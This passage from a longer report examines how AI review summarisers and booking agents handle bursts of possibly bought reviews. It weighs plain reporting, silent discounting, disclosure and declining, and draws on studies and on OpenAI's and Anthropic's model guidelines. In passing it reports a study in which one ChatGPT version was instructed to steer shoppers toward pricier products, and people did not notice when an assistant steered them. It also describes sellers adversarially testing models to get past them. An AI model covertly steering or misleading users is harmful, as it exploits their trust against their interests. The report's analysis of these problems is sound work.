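**Cynicism.** Models need many examples of fake-review campaigns, so trainers will probably include a higher share than a real shop has. In the test proposed above, 35% of pages have a campaign. If a clue is four times as likely with a campaign as without one, a test page with that clue has a 68% chance of having a campaign. In a shop where 5% of sellers cheat, the chance is 17%. A model that learned the higher rate would distrust many honest sellers, and a test with few honest pages wouldn't reveal it. Trainers can vary the rate, tell the model what it is, and score honest pages separately. Without separate scores, a defence can look successful while doing damage, as when FORGE's filters removed most of the real recommendations along with the fake ones.

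If one language model writes every planted review, the trained model may learn to recognise that writer. For example, a model trained on the reviews that Meng and colleagues used could score highly by learning o1's habits and still miss a review by a paid shopper. Having one writer produce both the planted reviews and the supposedly genuine ones removes this clue, but it also keeps the model from learning to use style, even though style sometimes identifies real campaigns. A better check is to keep some methods of faking out of training, as Schuster and colleagues did with source types, and then test the model on them.

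**Rewarding a manipulated average.** Scoring a model against a product's average star rating is convenient because every product has one, but it can reward the model for believing fake reviews. Fakes inflated ratings by an average of 0.7 stars in Gandhi and colleagues' study. If they raised a product's rating from 3.8 to 4.5, a model that correctly inferred 3.8 would score worse than one that answered 4.5. *SUMFORU* doesn't reward agreement with the average, but when a product has more than 50 reviews, it samples them to match the distribution of star ratings, which preserves any distortion. Human judges who see only the same reviews might not correct for it.

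Sellers can learn to fool a trained model, as they can with the detectors described earlier. Testers can prepare for this by having another model play the seller, with a fixed budget and repeated access to the model under test. They can also keep some of the pages secret.

The results of such a contest could be reported in dollars. Suppose bought reviews of the purifier cost about $19 each, as before. If the original model recommends the purifier after 13 of them and the trained model only after 40, training has raised the cost of a recommendation from about $250 to about $775. The seller may still pay that if the recommendation brings in another hundred sales that earn the seller $8 each.

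## Whether a summariser should discount reviews it suspects

A model may be able to estimate the likelihood that a seller bought a batch of reviews, but its developer still has to decide how the summary should use that estimate. Suppose a restaurant has collected 40 reviews in two years, of which 22 are favourable, mostly about the food, and 18 complain of long waits. Then 60 five-star reviews appear in one week, all praising the food and the quick service. The owner may have bought them, but it is also possible that a popular food writer brought in a crowd, or that the owner hired more waiters and asked every satisfied customer for a review.

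A summariser that suspects the new reviews could follow any of four policies.

| Policy | What the shopper reads |
|---|---|
| Report what the reviews say | "Diners love the food and the quick, friendly service, though some mention long waits." |
| Discount silently | "Diners are divided. Many enjoy the food, but nearly half complain of long waits." |
| Report and disclose the doubt | "Most of the 100 reviews praise the food and the quick service, but 60 of them arrived in a single week. Of the 40 earlier reviewers, 18 complained about long waits." |
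| Decline to summarise | "No summary is available for this restaurant at the moment." |

Plain reporting counts all 100 reviews, 82 of them favourable. Silent discounting drops the 60 new ones, which lowers the favourable share to 55% without telling the shopper why. The disclosure is about 165 characters long, so it would fit in one of Apple's summaries.

### The case for reporting what reviewers said

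The user asked what reviewers said, and 82 of the 100 reviews are favourable whatever the owner did, so a summariser that ignores 60 of them answers a different question. But the plain report in the table begins with "Diners love", which is a claim about people who ate there. If the people who wrote those 60 reviews never visited, that claim may be false, while "82 of the 100 reviews are favourable" is still true. Even this more careful wording can mislead, since most readers assume that restaurant reviewers have eaten at the restaurant.

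Suspicions are also often wrong. In the earlier example, more than a third of the reviews that a fairly accurate detector flagged were honest. Suppose owners bought two thirds of all bursts like this one. Out of 100 such restaurants, silent discounting would improve the summaries of about 67 and misdescribe about 33 honest ones. Plain reporting would describe the honest restaurants correctly but get the other 67 wrong. So a high error rate doesn't by itself favour plain reporting, because ignoring the suspicion leads to errors too.

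The summariser could try to split the difference. If the burst has a two in three chance of being bought, the expected favourable share is

2/3 × 55% + 1/3 × 82% = 64%

The 64% figure is sensible for making a decision, but it is a poor description because none of the 100 restaurants has 64% favourable reviews by either count. A sentence that mentions the burst and describes the older reviews separately is accurate for all 100.

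A stronger objection to discounting is that its mistakes would harm some businesses and customers more than others. Ignoring 60 new reviews would hardly affect a restaurant with 2,000 older ones, but a restaurant that opened last week might have no others. A summariser would also more often discount honest reviews from customers with unusual habits, such as people who have never reviewed anything before or who used a chatbot because English is not their first language.

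AI assistants may already put new businesses at a disadvantage. Zac and Gal gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. Some used ordinary search, and others had help from ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT told to steer them towards more expensive products. Those with AI help spent more, which Zac and Gal attribute partly to the assistants' preference for established brands over best sellers. They found no gain in quality, although they measured quality by Amazon ratings, which sellers can inflate. Discounting sudden praise could make it even harder for a new business to be recommended.

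But bought reviews also hurt newcomers. If the restaurant next door opened last week too and bought no reviews, a summariser that takes reviews at face value will make it look worse than a rival with 60 fake ones. The summariser can limit the harm to honest newcomers by discounting a burst of reviews only when other evidence suggests they are fake, such as reviewers who have also praised the same unrelated businesses.

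The last argument for explaining a discount is that it helps owners appeal. An owner who sees a high star rating above a lukewarm summary can't tell whether the model misread the reviews or discounted them, and so doesn't know whether to complain about the wording or produce booking records from the busy week. Platforms might reply that explaining a discount teaches cheats how to avoid it. That is a good reason not to disclose device and sign-in records, but the dates of reviews are usually public, so mentioning them reveals little.

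### The case for weighing them

Most people who read a summary of reviews want to know about the restaurant. Someone choosing where to take elderly parents wants to know whether they will wait an hour for a table, and cares about reviewers' opinions only as evidence of that. The question "What do reviewers say?" is literally about the reviews, but a friend who knew about the burst of reviews would mention it when answering.

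A summariser has to guess what the user wants. The owner might ask the same question to check for complaints, and a journalist might ask it to find out how the restaurant promotes itself. Discounting suspect reviews without saying so would fail both. Disclosure would suit the owner, the journalist and the family, because it gives them the tally and the reason for doubting it.

Summaries also hide the dates that would reveal the burst. A summariser can check those dates for a reader who would never scroll far enough to see the pattern. Defenders of plain reporting can cite Meng and colleagues and Gandhi and colleagues, who both found that people are bad at spotting fakes anyway. But Meng's readers judged reviews one at a time, mainly by their wording, whereas noticing a burst only requires looking at the dates.

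It is less clear that people would use the information well. In the shopping experiment by Akesson and colleagues, a general warning about fake reviews made people avoid the worst product but didn't help them find the best one. A note about one restaurant's reviews might work better because it is more specific and comes with the older complaints, but that needs testing. Price cuts and holidays also cause bursts of reviews, so notes could become so common that people stop reading them.

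An agent that books a table has a different problem, because it has to choose a restaurant and can't do so without giving the reviews some weight. Suppose the alternative is a restaurant with 70% favourable reviews that arrived steadily over the years, and suppose for simplicity that the favourable share is the chance of a good meal. Counting every review puts the restaurant with the burst ahead, at 82%. The weighted estimate of 64% puts it behind. The two are level when the chance that the burst was bought is

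(82 − 70) / (82 − 55) ≈ 44%

If the chance that the reviews are fake is higher than that, the agent should book the other restaurant. An agent that never discounts suspect reviews is in effect treating that chance as zero. The agent can still be open about its choice by telling the user, before it books, that it passed over a higher-rated restaurant and why.

Declining to summarise avoids saying anything false, but shoppers would probably fall back on the star rating, which includes all 60 suspect reviews, and they would lose the 18 complaints about waiting. On sites that accept reviews without a purchase, a competitor could also buy 60 glowing reviews for the restaurant to make its summary disappear. Silent discounting would withstand this attack if it removed only the burst. If the summariser also treated the burst as a sign of a bad restaurant, as it should under the earlier calculations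 when bad sellers cheat more, the attack would still hurt the restaurant. Declining makes more sense for a restaurant whose only reviews are the 60 new ones, because there is nothing else to report.

### How neutral are summaries already?

Models often change the tone of what they summarise, so plain reporting may not avoid judgement. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) found that summaries changed the sentiment of the original in about 26% of cases, averaged across the models they tested. The models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, and included GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemma 3 27B.

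An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), describes the method in detail. Four models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews, one text at a time. GPT-4o mini then labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. For Amazon reviews, the summary's label differed from the original's in 14.5% to 34.5% of cases, depending on which model wrote the summary.

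The direction of the changes matters for shoppers. Adding up the paper's figures for each kind of change in the Amazon reviews gives these totals:

| Model | Summary more favourable than the review | Summary less favourable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.6% | 7.3% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 10.7% | 23.8% |

Three of the models made reviews more favourable about as often as they made them less favourable, and Phi-3 Mini mostly toned down praise. These figures don't support the claim in ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* that the models tend to lean positive, although the later version of the study added two models, which may have behaved differently.

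A changed label also doesn't always mean a bad summary. In one example, a customer praises a Samsung tablet, then lists its faults and says they are returning it. GPT-4o mini labelled the review neutral but labelled GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary of it negative. The summary mentions the customisation options, the apps, the complaints about storage and battery life, and the return, which seems a fair account. The 26% therefore probably includes some reasonable summaries of mixed reviews.

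The researchers also tested how a change in tone affects readers. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The university calls this 32% more likely to buy, but the gap is 32 percentage points, or about 62% in relative terms. ScienceBlog adds that people were willing to pay 4.5% more after reading summaries that reframed reviews more positively.

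However, the researchers picked examples with extreme changes, such as a negative review that became positive. The experiment shows how much a badly distorted summary can influence people, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a typical one. Each summary also covered only one review. A summary of 100 reviews could average out some of these errors, or it could add new ones when the model chooses which reviews to mention.

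Asking a model for a neutral summary did not reliably produce one. Alessa and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to be an unbiased summariser that neither changed the sentiment nor left out any part of the text. On Amazon reviews, the share of changed labels rose slightly, from 14.5% to 15.2%, and the share of summaries that leaned towards the beginning of the review rose from 7.0% to 22.9%. If models also favour the beginning of a list of reviews, and the list starts with the newest, the restaurant's 60 new reviews would get extra weight that nobody had decided to give them.

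These results don't justify deliberately discounting suspected reviews. Accidental changes in tone affect honest and dishonest businesses alike, but discounting singles out particular businesses. The results weaken the idea that plain reporting is a safe, neutral default. They are also a reason to include counts in summaries, because anyone can check "18 of 40" against the page.

Google has gone further by building selection into an ad feature. *Google AI writes positive-only review summaries into Search ads in 4 markets* (Rijo, 2026) describes the feature, which is for English-language search ads in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. Google's AI collects reviews of a business from across the web and writes a short comment for its ad. Google states that the summaries "are positive only". Advertisers can't edit them, and Google shows them only when it predicts they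 will improve the ad's performance.

If the restaurant advertised, its comment might praise the quick service and would leave out all 18 complaints about waiting. Google requires the summaries to be grounded in real reviews, but the comment could accurately reflect every review it used and still give a false impression of the whole. Rijo notes that Google's help page doesn't name the sources of the reviews or explain whether a business with mostly bad reviews can still get a summary. People expect praise in an advertisement, which makes this less deceptive than the same text above a shop's reviews. But a reader who doesn't know about the rule may assume that a "review summary" is balanced.

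### What AI developers ask of their models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, on October 29, 2026 around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A summariser that privately gives 60 reviews no weight and presents the result as what "diners" think is not being open about what it did. If it suspects a campaign but still writes "Diners love the food", it hides its uncertainty. Telling readers about the suspicion and how it weighed the reviews would be more transparent in either case.

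*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the revised Spec on the gap between what users ask for and what they want. In it, OpenAI criticises a model that follows instructions only literally, because it fails in cases its users did not anticipate. It also criticises a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants, which it regards as a threat to human agency. OpenAI wants the model to raise relevant considerations and leave the decision to the user. The passage's example is an angry email that the user might regret sending. Applied to reviews, the same reasoning counts against both repeating suspect reviews without comment and silently discounting them.

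A new section of OpenAI's Model Spec covers how models should use context, including results from tools such as web search. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that a model facing something unclear, sensitive or expensive should state its assumption or ask, rather than decide silently. In OpenAI's example, an agent that pays bills automatically checks with the user when a payee's bank details change. An agent might also need to check before paying a large deposit to a restaurant whose review count more than doubled in a week. Models should also answer fully and accurately when users ask how they used context, so a summariser should tell a shopper who asks whether it left anything out. Much of the section, however, concerns memories and personal information and was not written with reviews in mind.

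In the previous edition, OpenAI (2025) also gave tool results and quoted text no authority, so by default a model should ignore any instructions they contain. That rule covers an instruction such as "Tell everyone to eat here", but not how far to believe a claim such as "The food was superb". According to Mowshowitz, the order of authority is essentially the same in the new edition. Developers rank above users, so a shop that builds a summariser on an OpenAI model has considerable freedom to decide how it treats suspect reviews, within OpenAI's own rules.

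In the previous edition, OpenAI also lists "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" among the errors a model might make, and suggests expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. A model that discloses its doubts could make this error by saying "The owner bought 60 reviews", which would be damaging and, in the earlier example, false about a third of the time. It could instead say that 60 reviews arrived in a single week, which it can see on the page.

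Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, deals more directly with unreliable sources. Anthropic asks Claude to be sceptical of content from low-quality or unreliable websites, to express beliefs with the confidence the evidence supports, and to volunteer information the user would want. These principles favour mentioning the burst. But Anthropic also accepts that Claude can answer within a framework that is clear from context, for example by explaining a religious teaching without endorsing it. A developer could argue that a review summary is such a framework because everyone understands that it reports other people's opinions. That argument is weaker when the summary says "diners" and the model suspects that many of the reviewers never ate at the restaurant.

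Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the Claude constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Here, both approaches give a summariser reason to disclose a serious doubt, but neither specifies how strong the doubt has to be or what to do when the summary has room for only one sentence. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Model Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't help with hard cases. Even clear guidance would not guarantee the behaviour, since OpenAI acknowledges that its released models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as Cornelißen points out.

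### What a platform owes, and what an assistant owes

A platform that holds account data should settle most of these doubts before its summariser runs. If refunds, devices or shared reviewers show that the owner bought the 60 reviews, the platform should remove them from the page and the star rating as well as from the summary. Discounting them only in the summary would give people who read it a different account of the restaurant from people who look at the reviews or the rating. It would also let the platform keep whatever it earns from the inflated rating while claiming to have fixed the problem.

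If the evidence is inconclusive, the platform can leave the new reviews out of the summary while it investigates. It should then say so, for example by noting that the summary covers reviews up to a certain date. It should also tell the restaurant's owner what happened, set a time limit, and accept evidence such as booking records. The platform has this duty to the owner because its summary may be the first thing every visitor to the page reads, so one mistake can drive away a large share of an honest restaurant's customers. Another reason is that only the platform can correct the mistake at its source.

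An outside assistant can't do most of this because it lacks the account data, can't ask the owner for records and has no authority to remove anything. But it can report the pattern it sees, separate the older reviews from the new ones, and look for an innocent explanation, such as a newspaper article about the restaurant that week. If it could read only eight of the 100 reviews, it should tell the user that too, because eight reviews sorted by date might all come from the burst.

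The assistant's main duty is to the person who asked. Zac and Gal think proposals to give AI intermediaries "fiduciary-like duties" deserve serious consideration. Such duties would require an assistant to put its users' interests ahead of those of advertisers or platforms. For a user who asks where to eat, that means weighing the reviews and explaining the result, even if the restaurant would prefer a plain tally. People in Zac and Gal's experiment did not notice when an assistant steered them, so the duty can't depend on users noticing that an assistant has discounted reviews without telling them.

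The assistant should still be fair to the restaurant, mainly in how it words its doubts. It should describe the burst of reviews without alleging fraud, and treat a burst of angry reviews as cautiously as a burst of praise.
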